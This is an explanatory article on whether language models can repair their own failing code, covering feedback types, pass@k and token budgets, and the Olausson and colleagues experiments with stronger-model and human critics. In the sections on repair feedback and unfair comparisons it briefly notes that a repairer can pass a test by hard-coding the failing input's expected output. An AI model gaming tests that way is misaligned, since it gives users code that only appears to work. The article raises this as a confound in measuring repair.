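# Feedback quality as the bottleneck in language-model code self-repair

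## What happens when a language model repairs its own code?

A large language model is a computer system that has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of it. Much of that text was source code, so the model can write a small program from a description in ordinary words, but the program may not work. *Self-repair* is a loop in which software runs the program against a set of tests and the model revises it if a test fails, much as human programmers debug their own work.

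After its program fails a test, the model must be told that the program is wrong before it tries again. The text it receives, called *feedback*, can be a single sentence with no detail or a paragraph from an expert who has found the faulty line. Since 2023, researchers have varied the feedback to see how much a repair's success depends on it.

### A task, its tests and a faulty program

Most of these experiments use small, self-contained tasks. Each task has a written description and a set of *unit tests*, each of which pairs an input with the output that a correct program must give. A program counts as correct if it passes every test, though it may still fail on untested inputs.

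One example is the first task in a beginners' contest on AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site. The input is today's day of the week, abbreviated as SUN to SAT. The program must print the number of days until the next Sunday, and the description adds "tomorrow or later" in brackets. The answer is 1 on a Saturday, and 7 on a Sunday because today does not count.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, got this wrong. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, print the program it wrote. The program puts the seven abbreviations in a list that begins with SUN and looks up today's position in the list. Python counts positions from 0, so SUN has position 0 and SAT has position 6. The last line does the arithmetic:

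`print((7 - days.index(S)) % 7)`

The percent sign is Python's modulo operator, which gives the remainder after a division. If *i* is today's position, the program prints (7 − *i*) mod 7. On a Wednesday, *i* is 3, so the program correctly prints 4. On a Sunday, *i* is 0, and dividing 7 by 7 leaves no remainder, so the program prints 0, but the test's expected output is 7.

For the other six days, 7 − *i* is between 1 and 6, so taking the remainder doesn't change it. The modulo changes the result only for Sunday, where it causes the error, so deleting its three characters fixes the program. The only difficult part of the repair is identifying which characters to delete.

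### The four stages

Olausson and colleagues divide self-repair into four stages:

1. A model reads the description and writes a program.
2. Ordinary software, with no model involved, runs the program on the unit tests. If every test passes, the loop stops. Otherwise the software returns an *error message*, which contains either the exception that crashed the program or an input on which the program gave the wrong output.
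3. A *critic* reads the description, the program and the error message, and writes an explanation of the fault.
4. A *repairer* reads all of this, together with the explanation, and writes a new version of the program, which goes back to the tests.

The critic writes the explanation and can be the model that wrote the program, a different model, or a person. The repairer is the model that rewrites the program after reading this feedback. The critic produces feedback *f* from the task *t*, the faulty program *p* and the error message *e*, and the repairer produces a new program from (*t*, *p*, *e*, *f*). Simpler loops leave out the critic, so the repairer works from (*t*, *p*, *e*) alone.

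The error message *e* records what happened when the program ran, while the explanation *f* is an opinion about why it happened and can be mistaken.

Olausson and colleagues told a model acting only as critic to explain the fault in two or three sentences at most, without writing any code. They then gave that explanation to a model acting only as repairer, as if it came from a user who had "spent some time debugging the program". The repairer's instructions gave it no reason to doubt the explanation.

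Often one model receives the failed program and, in a single reply, explains the failure and then writes the corrected code. A language model produces text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text before it, so the new code depends on the model's own diagnosis, even if the diagnosis is wrong. It therefore makes sense to distinguish the critic, which explains the failure, from the repairer, which writes the new code, even when one model plays both roles. Researchers can then replace the critic, keep the same repairer, and test whether more repairs succeed.

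### What the repairer reads

Suppose the Sunday program has just failed its test. The least that a repairer can receive is a *pass/fail signal*. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeedbackEval*, a benchmark for comparing kinds of feedback, use a fixed sentence for this:

> The code is wrong. Please fix it.

The repairer has the task, the program and the new information that the program contains a fault. It still has to find an input that fails, the correct output for that input, the line responsible and the change to make. A careful second reading of "tomorrow or later" might be enough for the Sunday task, but being told only that a fault exists would help much less with a program of two hundred lines.

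An error message narrows the search. For this program it amounts to:

> Input: SUN. Program output: 0. Expected output: 7.

The repairer now has the symptom but still has to trace it to a cause. An easy way to skip that step is to add a special case that prints 7 whenever the input is SUN. That repair is correct here because Sunday is the only exception. In most tasks, however, the failing input is one of many that would fail, and a patch for that input alone doesn't fix the others.

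Error messages also differ in the information they give. If GPT-4 had misspelled the name of its list, Python would have stopped with an exception and given the number of the offending line. The repairer would have known where to look but learned nothing about the intended output. The Sunday message gives the intended output but not the location of the fault. Dai and colleagues also test messages from a static analyser, a tool that inspects code without running it. Such a tool would help little here, because the Sunday program is valid Python with an arithmetic error.

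A *critique* is an explanation in words, written by a model. Olausson and colleagues illustrate their loop with a correct one for this very task. It points out that the code mishandles SUN, and then continues:

> This can be fixed by removing the modulo operation.

That leaves the repairer with almost nothing to do except find the operator and delete it. But the critic now has to diagnose the fault instead. When the same model fills both roles, it is not obvious that this helps, since a model that could find the fault as critic could perhaps have found it as repairer.

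A critique can also be wrong. Here is one invented for the purpose:

> The list of days should start with Monday, so every position is off by one. Move SUN to the end of the list.

The incorrect critique is as fluent and specific as the correct one. A repairer that followed it exactly would produce a program that prints 0 on Mondays, 5 on Wednesdays and 1 on Sundays, and gets all seven days wrong where the original got one wrong. To avoid this, the repairer must also notice that the critique does not fit the evidence. If every position were off by one, the original program could hardly have been right about Saturday.

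Real critiques go wrong in similar ways. In another example from Olausson and colleagues, the program must find the winner of an election, meaning the candidate with more votes than any other. GPT-4's program required more than half of all votes, and the critique suggested accepting exactly half as well. In the failing test the leader had four votes out of eleven, so that change would have left the wrong answer the same.

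The last kind of feedback is a person's explanation. One participant in the study by Olausson and colleagues looked at the Sunday program and wrote:

> The logic is incorrect. There should be no modulo operator.

Another participant, who saw a nearly identical program for the same task, advised checking the result before printing it and setting it to 7 if it is 0. Both pieces of advice are right, but the first only names the fault, while the second supplies two lines of Python that the repairer can copy. An experimenter testing whether *explanations* help has to watch for this, because feedback that contains the solution would help even a repairer that could only copy it. Human feedback can also be wrong. On a different task, a participant advised starting a running minimum at negative infinity, which no later number could replace.

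People are also slow and expensive, so benchmarks often imitate their feedback. Dai and colleagues have a model write two kinds of critique, one without seeing a correct solution and one with the faulty program and a correct solution side by side. The second kind, called a *reference-informed critique*, is meant to resemble an expert reviewer's advice. It is only useful in experiments, because a user who already had a correct solution would not need a repair. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), a replication of the FeedbackEval work, lists "human feedback" among the kinds that the original study compared, but adds that a model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated it. Below, "a person's explanation" always means one that a person wrote.

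Studies also differ in whether one kind of feedback replaces another or is added to it. Olausson and colleagues give the repairer the critique in addition to the error message. Dai and colleagues supply each kind separately, then add a mixed condition that joins the test results, the analyser's messages, the bare signal and the reference-informed critique into one text. A gain from critiques therefore means in the first design that the critique added something to the error message, and in the second that it did better than the error message would have done in its place.

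### The benchmarks

Six public collections of tasks come up repeatedly in the research:

- HumanEval consists of 164 short Python problems, with 7.7 unit tests each on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote the problems by hand so that models would not have met the solutions in training.
- APPS is larger and harder, with 5,000 training problems and 5,000 test problems at three levels: introductory, interview and competition. Most ask for a whole program that reads input and prints output. The Sunday task is one of them.
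- MBPP contains short Python exercises, 500 of them in its test set, with three unit tests each.
- CodeContests is a collection of problems from programming competitions, which DeepMind assembled to train and test its AlphaCode system.
- BigCodeBench sets practical Python tasks that require calls to many existing software libraries.
- SWE-bench Verified takes real issues from open-source Python projects, checked by human reviewers, and asks for a change to a large existing codebase.

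A benchmark's tests can both provide feedback during repair and grade the final program, but some studies show the model only some of them. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early repair method that showed the model one of the three tests for each MBPP problem and kept the other two for grading. A program can pass the visible test and still be wrong, so even the pass/fail signal is not fully reliable.

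The benchmarks also differ in whose mistakes the model is fixing. In HumanEval and APPS, the model writes a program from scratch, so any fault is its own. In SWE-bench Verified, the original fault is in the project's existing code, and self-repair in the strict sense begins only when the model's first patch fails. FeedbackEval includes both failed attempts by a model and correct programs into which Dai and colleagues inserted errors, using fixed rules or a model.

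### Two claims about the loop

One claim in this research is that feedback quality limits repair. On this view, the repairer can usually fix a fault once it has an accurate description of it, and the loop fails because the critic does not supply one, especially when a model is examining its own program. The Sunday program fits this view well because the edit was trivial and the diagnosis was harder, but it is a very small program. In a harder task, the repairer might receive a perfect diagnosis and still be unable to write the code, or might ignore the diagnosis, and better feedback would not solve either problem.

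The other claim concerns the extra computation that repair requires. Every repair takes at least one more call to a model, which could instead have generated a *fresh sample*, a new program written from the task description alone. A model's output is partly random, so the same description can lead to different programs, and a second attempt at the Sunday task might leave out the modulo. If a method has a fixed *budget* for each task, meaning a set number of programs or of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) that it may generate, each repair leaves less for fresh samples. Olausson and colleagues asked whether the same budget would have solved more tasks without the repair methods of their day. The answer depends partly on the first claim, because a repair that starts from a wrong diagnosis can use as much of the budget as one that starts from a right one.

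## How can one tell whether repair is worth its cost?

Reports on self-repair loops often give both the share of tasks the model solved with its first program and the share it had solved by the last round of repair. The second figure is usually higher, but this is weak evidence that repair helps, because the model would also have solved some of the remaining tasks by starting from scratch.

That effect can be large. Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex model on HumanEval in 2021 and found that it solved 28.8% of the problems with one program each. When they let it write 100 programs per problem, without feedback or revision, and counted a problem as solved if any program passed, it solved 70.2%.

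Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, makes the same point about Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. Three rounds take seven model calls, one for the first answer and two for each round. If the last answer is better than the first, the improvement may come from the criticism or simply from making more calls. Self-Refine should therefore be compared with seven independent attempts.

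### Pass@k

The usual measure of independent attempts is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* fresh samples passes all the tests. Suppose that a fresh sample for some task passes with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent samples all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

> pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each sample independently has a probability *p* = 0.1 of solving a task, at least one of ten samples solves it 65% of the time. A benchmark's pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples solves a task, averaged over the benchmark's tasks.

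Nobody knows *p* exactly, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from a finite number of programs. Chen and colleagues generate *n* programs per task, count the number *c* that pass, and calculate

> 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* programs that contain no correct one. If 2 programs out of 10 pass, for example, then 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only failures, which gives a pass@5 of 78%. It is tempting to put the observed rate of 0.2 into the first formula instead, but that gives 67%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. It comes out too low on average, which would make fresh samples look like a weaker rival than they are.

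### Counting the programs in a loop

A repair loop also generates several programs per task, but they are not independent, since each repair starts from an earlier failure. Olausson and colleagues handle this by treating the whole process as a *repair tree*. The task description is the root. The model writes n_p first programs from it, and each wrong program then branches into n_fr repairs, each with its own critique. The full tree contains

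> k = n_p + n_p × n_fr

programs, and Olausson and colleagues compare its chance of containing a correct one with pass@k for the same *k*. Ten first programs with one repair each make 20 programs, and two first programs with ten repairs each make 22. Two trees of almost the same size can therefore divide their budget very differently between new programs and repairs.

Olausson and colleagues generated one very large tree per task, with 50 initial programs, and randomly drew 1,000 smaller trees from it for each combination of n_p and n_fr. Generating a separate set of trees for every combination would have taken too much compute.

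As they acknowledge, *k* counts only programs and leaves out the critiques, which the model has to generate too. So they also report *pass@t*, which measures a method's average pass rate against the average number of tokens it generated, including critiques. They calculate it in two ways. In the batched version, the model writes all its first programs at once and, if none passes, all the repairs at once. In the sequential version, it writes one program and tries to repair it before starting another, much as a person would with a chat assistant. The main trends were the same in both versions, though repair looked somewhat less useful in the sequential one.

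Pass@t counts only the tokens a model generates, not those it reads. This favours repair, because a model repairing code reads far more than one that starts again from only the problem description. The size of the advantage depends on what the provider charges for input tokens. Mirzaei, who repeated an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, also counts only generated tokens, whereas the earlier study counted both.

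### The break-even point

Suppose a program has failed and the budget allows another attempt. A fresh sample would pass with probability *p*, and a repair with probability *r*. If the budget limits the number of programs, each option uses one, so repair is better when *r* is greater than *p*.

If the budget is in tokens, the critique has to be paid for as well. Let c_p be the number of tokens in a program and c_f the number in the feedback. When attempts are independent, a method that succeeds with probability *q* needs 1/*q* attempts on average, so fresh samples cost c_p/*p* tokens per success and repairs cost (c_f + c_p)/*r*. Repair is cheaper when

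> r / (c_f + c_p) > p / c_p

If a program is 300 tokens and a critique is 200, a repair attempt uses 500 tokens and a fresh sample uses 300. Repair therefore takes fewer tokens per success only if its success rate, *r*, is more than 500/300, or about 1.67, times the success rate of a fresh sample, *p*. If *p* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.3, a repair attempt is more likely to succeed than a fresh sample, but repair takes about 1,670 tokens per success, compared with 1,500 for fresh samples.

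The factor depends heavily on the length of the critique. Ordinary software produces error messages without using generated tokens, so a loop without a critic breaks even at *r* = *p*. If a critic writes 3,000 tokens about a 300-token program, *r* must be eleven times *p* to break even. Many current models, however, generate long reasoning before they write code. If a fresh program therefore uses 3,300 tokens and the critique adds only 200, the factor falls to 1.06, and the two ways of counting give nearly the same result.

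The formula assumes that repairs are independent, which is only roughly true. In one experiment, Olausson and colleagues sampled 25 repairs for each critique. For one faulty program, all 25 repairs passed when GPT-4 had read one of its own critiques, and none passed when it had read another. A tenth repair from the same bad critique is therefore much less likely to pass than the average *r*, and the formula fits best when each repair comes with a new critique.

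### Why fresh samples get worse as failures mount

The right value of *p* for this comparison is lower than the benchmark's pass@1, because a loop only repairs programs that have failed, and failures come disproportionately from hard tasks.

Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems for which a Codex program passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, an average of 0.36. If the model tries each problem equally often, the easy problem accounts for just 5% of the failed attempts, so the average chance that the next fresh sample passes after a failure is 0.12. After five failures in a row on the same problem, it is 0.05. The average falls because the failures come mostly from the two harder problems, even though the model's chance of solving each problem hasn't changed.

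The same is true of a whole benchmark. One simple assumption is that *p* varies across tasks according to a Beta distribution, a standard choice for modeling probabilities, with parameters 0.5 and 1.5. Many tasks are then almost impossible for the model and a few are easy. The mean of a Beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both, here 0.5/2 = 0.25. Each failure adds 1 to the second parameter, so after *m* failures the mean is 0.5/(2 + *m*). The table gives the break-even values of *r* for repair, again with 200-token critiques and 300-token programs.

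| Failed samples so far | Mean *p*, and the *r* needed per program | *r* needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.208 |
| 5 | 0.071 | 0.119 |
| 10 | 0.042 | 0.069 |

Repair starts only after a sample has failed, and at that point a new sample succeeds 16.7% of the time, down from a pass@1 of 25%. A repair success rate of 20% is therefore better per program, but with these lengths repair is still worse per token.

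The same distribution shows that a rise from the first round to the last can be misleading. One fresh sample solves 25% of the tasks and six solve 58%. A loop with five rounds of repair also makes six attempts, so it could show the same improvement even if its feedback were useless.

Repair also gets harder on the tasks that remain. In 2023, Olausson and colleagues found that 28.8% of GPT-4's repairs passed on introductory APPS tasks and 8.6% on competition tasks. They conclude that success at writing programs and success at repairing them tend to rise and fall together, which makes it difficult to predict which will be higher on a given set of tasks. A comparison with *k* fresh samples automatically accounts for the decline in fresh sampling's success, since later samples matter only on tasks that the earlier ones failed, which tend to be harder.

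### Loops without tests

So far the tests have been an *oracle*, a reliable check of whether a program is correct. The loop stops as soon as a program passes, so it never damages a correct one. Without an oracle, the model may break a correct program by trying to repair it.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, describe such loops with a model that has only two states, right and wrong. A wrong program becomes right in the next round with probability p_cw, and a right one stays right with probability p_cc. If a share *a* of programs is right before a round, the share afterwards is

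> a × p_cc + (1 − a) × p_cw

Xie and colleagues set p_cw, the chance that a round corrects a wrong program, to 0.3 and p_cc, the chance that a correct program stays correct, to 0.9 for what they call strong critiquing. If 10% of programs are correct at the start, 9% stay correct after the first round and another 27% are corrected, for a total of 36%. The second round raises the total to 51.6%. For weak critiquing, where p_cw is 0.15 and p_cc is 0.7, the total after the first round is only 20.5%.

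In each loop, the share of correct programs settles where the loop breaks as many programs as it fixes, at p_cw / (1 − p_cc + p_cw). That is 75% for strong critiquing and 33% for weak. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the same limit and show that it does not depend on the starting point. Weak critiquing would therefore take a model that starts at 90% down to 64.5% in the first round, and towards 33% in later rounds. As *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) notes, most answers end up correct only if the chance of fixing a wrong one exceeds the chance of breaking a right one.

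With an oracle, p_cc = 1, so the share of correct programs after *t* rounds is 1 − (1 − p_cw)ᵗ(1 − *a*), where *a* is the starting share. This share can only rise with more rounds. If repairs succeed as often as fresh samples, so that p_cw and *a* both equal *p*, the formula becomes the one for pass@k with *k* = *t* + 1.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on eight models and eight datasets, including HumanEval. They estimated the two probabilities from a single round of asking the question again, and the predicted curve closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds. They did not test loops with external feedback.

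The figures that Xie and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from 2024, provide another check on the formula. On CodeContests, 7.88% of the model's first programs were right. One round of self-critique without test results fixed 2.30% of all programs and broke 1.82%. These rates give a p_cc of 0.77, slightly better than in the "weak" setting, but a p_cw of only 0.025, a sixth of the weak value. The formula predicts 9.3% accuracy after five rounds, and the measured accuracy was 9.2%. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, the same calculation predicts a rise from 30.5% to 37.6%, but accuracy fell to 29.6%.

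The likely weakness is the assumption that both probabilities stay the same from round to round. If the easily repaired programs are fixed first, p_cw should fall, just as *p* does for fresh samples. *MarkovScale* (2026), which uses the same two states, describes them as "a deliberate coarse-grained abstraction". The two states help explain why a loop can stall or do harm, but they do not reliably predict its results.

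Fresh sampling also solves fewer problems without tests, because the model has to pick one of the samples. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 77.5% of HumanEval when Chen and colleagues used the tests to choose among 100 samples. It solved 44.5% when they chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, and 37.7% with a single sample. A repair loop that has no access to tests should therefore be compared with fresh samples chosen by a method that also has no access to tests, rather than with pass@k.

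### What spoils a comparison

A comparison at equal budgets can still be unfair, commonly because the feedback comes from the same tests that later grade the program. Olausson and colleagues use the full set of tests for both purposes. They also stop drawing fresh samples once one passes, so both methods benefit from the tests, but only the repair model receives a failing input and its expected output, and it could pass that test by hard-coding the answer. Reserving some tests for grading, as the self-debugging study did with MBPP, removes most of this advantage.

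Information from tests can also make critiques look better than they are. Xie and colleagues label the results that relied on unit tests. With Qwen2.5-Coder as both critic and repairer, 11.76% of revised programs on CodeContests were correct when the critic had seen test results, and 8.36% when it had not. Without the label, a reader might credit the whole difference to the model's skill as a critic. Mirzaei cites a related problem in work on reasoning, where some reported gains from self-correction came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop.

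Uncounted tokens are another source of error. Mirzaei gives 300 tokens as a typical length for a single chain of reasoning and 1,600 for three rounds of self-criticism, but a study that counts only final answers would treat these as equal. A method can also look efficient because it never attempts a repair. Reflexion lets a model reflect and retry when it marks its answer wrong. The smallest model Mirzaei tested marked all its answers correct, so it never retried. Reflexion scored well for the number of tokens it used, but only because it had become a single attempt.

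A less obvious problem is the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A low temperature favours the most probable text, which tends to help a single attempt, while a higher one gives more varied programs, which helps when only one of many has to pass. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Xie and colleagues sampled first programs at 0.7 but had the repairer always choose the most probable next token, so some of the gain from first program to revision may have come from the change in temperature. Their comparisons between critics are safer, since every critic's revisions used the same setting. Olausson and colleagues avoided the problem by using 0.8 throughout.

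Small benchmarks also make these comparisons noisy. Mirzaei estimates that with 100 questions, the 95% interval around the difference between two methods extends about 3 to 8 percentage points on either side, which is larger than many of the gains in dispute.

### How often studies match budgets

In *Beyond Passing Tests* (October 2026), Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to make generated code more readable, efficient or secure. Only 59% reported anything about computation or cost. Among the 17 studies of self-refinement, where a model critiques and revises its own code, only 24% did, and Kadam found none that compared the method with fresh samples at the same budget. Kadam also concludes that baselines seldom get an equal budget and that gains shrink when they do, but cites Olausson and colleagues for the second claim, so it does not independently support their result.

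Kadam's experiments compare ten techniques on four models with budgets of 4, 8 and 16 calls. The reference method, best-of-n, uses all its calls to generate fresh samples, discards those that fail the public tests, and keeps the one with the fewest warnings from code-analysis tools. With four calls, Self-Refine left 0.92 to 4.08 fewer maintainability problems per thousand lines than a single program, but 4.16 to 5.36 more than best-of-n with the same number of calls.

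That count favours best-of-n, which selects programs partly by the same warnings. But Self-Refine was also no better in 15 of 16 comparisons on measures that best-of-n did not use for selection, such as security tests and code complexity.

Kadam then ran 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. By simple averages, 51 of them improved on a single program in the respect they were designed for. Only one beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error, and chance alone would produce about one such result among 66 techniques. Another 22 did measurably worse than best-of-n. Two other studies from 2026 found similar results for small models. Mirzaei found no method that reliably beat repeated sampling on mathematics when using the same number of tokens. *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression* (2026) reports that none of 26 methods for selecting, checking or repairing code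 reliably beat repeated sampling with the same amount of computation.

Kadam's results bear only indirectly on self-repair after a failed test. Most of the techniques are meant to improve the quality of code rather than its correctness, and the Self-Refine loop uses the model's own opinion as feedback rather than an error message. The budgets were also matched by number of calls rather than tokens, and the iterative methods often stopped early, using about 60% of their available calls. They may therefore have done worse than best-of-n partly because they used less computation.

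## Does repair improve when a better debugger explains the fault?

Olausson and colleagues tested whether feedback quality limits repair in two 2023 experiments, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. Both experiments kept the model that repaired the code but replaced the one that explained the fault, first with a stronger model and then with people. They are still the main evidence for this claim, although the models are several generations old.

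### A stronger model as critic

The first experiment used Code Llama, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each pairing, the weaker model wrote the first programs and repaired those that failed, while the stronger model critiqued the failed programs but was not allowed to write code.

Olausson and colleagues ran these pairings on HumanEval and on 300 APPS tasks. The table gives the repair success rates. The last column shows how the critic model did when it explained and repaired its own failed programs.

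| Tasks | Repairer | Critic | Repairer with its own explanations | Repairer with the critic's explanations | Critic model repairing its own programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code Llama | GPT-3.5 | 9.1% | 20.1% | 22.4% |
| HumanEval | Code Llama | GPT-4 | 9.1% | 39.3% | 49.6% |
| APPS | Code Llama | GPT-3.5 | 1.1% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| APPS | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 4.7% | 11.5% | 10.8% |

Feedback from each stronger critic at least doubled the weaker model's repair success rate. With that feedback, the model also solved more tasks than it did with the same budget of fresh samples.

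In the last row, GPT-3.5 repaired 11.5% of its programs using GPT-4's explanations, slightly more than the 10.8% that GPT-4 managed on its own programs. GPT-3.5 still did all the rewriting. If rewriting had held it back, it should have stayed well behind GPT-4 even with better explanations. The result suggests that GPT-3.5 had mainly lacked a correct diagnosis.

That inference is weakened by the fact that the two models were repairing different programs. GPT-3.5 fails on some easy tasks that GPT-4 gets right the first time, and those failures may be easy to fix, which would make GPT-3.5 look better at repair than it is. Olausson and colleagues point to a possible bias in the other direction, since a weaker model's programs may be further from correct and so harder to repair. A cleaner test would give both models the same faulty programs with the same explanations.

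With GPT-4's explanations, GPT-3.5 matched GPT-4's repair rate on introductory APPS tasks but not on competition tasks. On introductory tasks, it repaired 29.1% of its programs, against 28.8% for GPT-4 alone. On competition tasks, the explanations raised its repair rate from 1.5% to 3.3%, about a quarter of the way to GPT-4's 8.6%. Perhaps GPT-3.5 could not write the algorithms that competition tasks need, even when GPT-4 described them, or perhaps GPT-4's explanations were worse on hard tasks.

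The same model wrote the first programs in both conditions, so different starting programs cannot explain the rise within a row. But part of the rise could come from a change in procedure. A model working alone wrote its explanation and new code in a single reply, whereas an outside critic's explanation was supplied separately. Comparing the two HumanEval rows avoids this problem, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both acted as outside critics for Code Llama. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised the success rate from 20.1% to 39.3%, the cleanest evidence in the experiment that the critic matters.

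Why the better critic helped is less clear. GPT-4 could solve many of these tasks itself, so its explanations may have described a correct method as well as located the fault. Banning code from the explanations limits such hints but doesn't remove them, so the success rate alone doesn't show whether the gain came from better diagnosis or from hints at the solution.

At least one later paper misreports which model did the repair. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* that the largest gains appeared when "a stronger model repairs a weaker model's drafts", but the stronger model only explained the fault, and the weaker model repaired the code. The distinction matters because a stronger model that rewrites a program can ignore the draft and write its own solution.

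In an experiment by Xiang and colleagues, a reviewer model reads a draft program without running it and returns a final version. On 116 LiveCodeBench tasks, 71.6% of GPT-5.5's drafts were correct, compared with 89.7% of the final versions after Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed them. But Opus solved 91.4% of the same tasks without a draft, so the improvement may have nothing to do with its skill at finding GPT-5.5's mistakes.

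### People as critics

GPT-4 was the strongest model in the study, so no other model could serve as a better debugger. Olausson and colleagues instead recruited 15 graduate students and one professional machine-learning engineer. They chose 20 APPS tasks and two failing GPT-4 programs for each. Each participant received five programs matched to their experience and explained in their own words what each program was doing wrong.

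Two people explained each of the 40 programs, and Olausson and colleagues compared these 80 explanations with 80 of GPT-4's own, also two per program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation, or 4,000 in total. Both sets of repairs started from the same faulty programs, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of the first experiment.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Success with GPT-4's explanations | Success with people's explanations |
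|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 14 | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 3 | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3 | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 20 | 33.3% | 52.6% |

GPT-4's repairs succeeded 1.58 times as often with people's explanations as with its own. The ratio was about 1.5 on introductory tasks and 4 on competition tasks, which Olausson and colleagues take as a sign that GPT-4's debugging falls further behind people's as code gets more complex. But that trend rests on very few tasks. Of the 44 successful repairs that used people's explanations on competition tasks, 39 came from a single task.

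The averages also hide large differences between programs. These three examples show how many of the 25 repairs passed after each explanation:

| Program | GPT-4's two explanations | People's two explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory task 4347, program B | 0 and 0 | 25 and 25 |
| Competition task 3286, program A | 2 and 6 | 10 and 25 |
| Introductory task 4514, program A | 15 and 21 | 1 and 16 |

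In the last example people did worse than GPT-4, and one person's explanation led to a single successful repair.

Olausson and colleagues print these counts for all 40 programs, which allows some calculations that are not in their paper. People's explanations led to more successful repairs than GPT-4's on 20 programs, fewer on 5 and the same number on 15. On nine programs, none of the 100 repairs passed, whether a person or GPT-4 had explained the fault.

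Repairs from the same explanation tend to pass or fail together, and the two programs for a task may share a fault, so it is safer to treat each task as one observation than to count all 4,000 repairs separately. People were ahead on 14 of the 20 tasks, behind on 2 and level on 4. The 95% interval for the average difference is about 8 to 31 percentage points. People's advantage is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, and three tasks account for just over half of it.

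### How much of the gap was accuracy?

Olausson and colleagues read all 160 explanations to find out why the ones written by people worked better. They judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 from people. Seven of the people's explanations expressed doubt, with phrases such as "it appears", while none of GPT-4's did.

Only 2 of the 80 human explanations were coded as containing pseudocode or Python, not counting single statements such as `x = 5`. Copying code that people had supplied therefore cannot explain the result, though a single statement is sometimes the whole repair, as it would be for the Sunday program.

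Olausson and colleagues attribute the gap to people's accuracy, their greater readiness to suggest large changes when the program needed them, and their expression of doubt. The figures support accuracy much better than the other two factors. People suggested large changes slightly more often, in 23 explanations against GPT-4's 18, but the shares were almost equal among explanations that seemed correct (21 of 73 for people and 13 of 48 for GPT-4). Doubt appeared in only seven explanations, too few to account for most of the gap even if it had raised the number of successful repairs for each from zero to 25.

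A rough calculation, which again is not in the paper, shows how much accuracy might explain. Suppose that a plainly inaccurate explanation never leads to a successful repair. GPT-4's explanations led to 666 successes in total. All of these would then come from its 48 other explanations, with 25 repairs each:

> 666 / (48 × 25) = 55.5%

People's explanations led to 1,052 successes, which would come from the 73 that were not plainly inaccurate:

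> 1,052 / (73 × 25) = 57.6%

On this assumption, accurate explanations led to successful repairs about equally often whether GPT-4 or a person wrote them. If GPT-4 had been accurate 73 times out of 80, its overall success rate would have been 50.6% rather than 33.3%, so accuracy alone would account for about nine tenths of the gap between GPT-4 and people.

But this answer depends heavily on the assumption that repairs never pass after an inaccurate explanation. The repairer also sees the program and the error message, so it may sometimes succeed despite a wrong explanation. If 20% of repairs passed after an inaccurate explanation, then repairs after an accurate one would have passed about 42% of the time when GPT-4 wrote it and 56% when a person did. Accuracy would then explain only a little over a third of the gap, and people's accurate explanations would also have been better in some other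 way.

The counts for individual explanations are consistent with the assumption but don't prove it. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 41 led to no successful repair, so all 32 inaccurate ones could be among them. Of the people's explanations, 28 led to no successful repair. At most seven of those were plainly inaccurate, so at least 21 looked right to the researchers but still failed all 25 times. Some may have been incomplete or subtly wrong. In other cases, the program may have had a second fault, or GPT-4 may have been unable to write the code.

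Settling the question requires knowing whether each explanation was accurate and how many repairs succeeded with it, but the paper reports the accuracy judgements only as totals. Data for each explanation would allow a comparison between accurate and inaccurate explanations of the same program. This matters because critics probably make more mistakes on programs that are hard to repair anyway. A better test would be an experiment in which researchers change one fact in each accurate explanation to make it wrong, keep the length and style the same, and count the repairs that pass with each version.

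The accuracy judgements also need checking. Olausson and colleagues made them "at a cursory glance" and report no measure of agreement between readers. A reader who knows that a person wrote an explanation may judge it more kindly, so a repeat of the judgements should hide who wrote each explanation.

### What the participants had to work with

Along with the program, each participant saw the error message and two explanations by GPT-4, which they were free to use or ignore. Some of their advantage could therefore have come from recognising which explanation was right.

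Choosing the better of GPT-4's two explanations could account for only about half of the gap, if participants saw the same two that the researchers tested, as the description of the study suggests. Someone who always picked the better one and passed it on unchanged would have raised the success rate from 33% to 43%. The rest must come from something that people added. For the first program in the table above, for example, neither of GPT-4's explanations led to a successful repair, while each of the people's explanations led to 25.

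People also had more ways to investigate the fault than GPT-4 did. Their instructions allowed them to run the code, work on paper and search online, and suggested spending about an hour on the whole study, or at most 12 minutes per program. GPT-4 wrote its explanation in one pass without running anything. Olausson and colleagues did not record how long people took, so we don't know how much time the better explanations required. They say they did not intend a direct comparison between human help and self-repair, because they did not measure people's effort.

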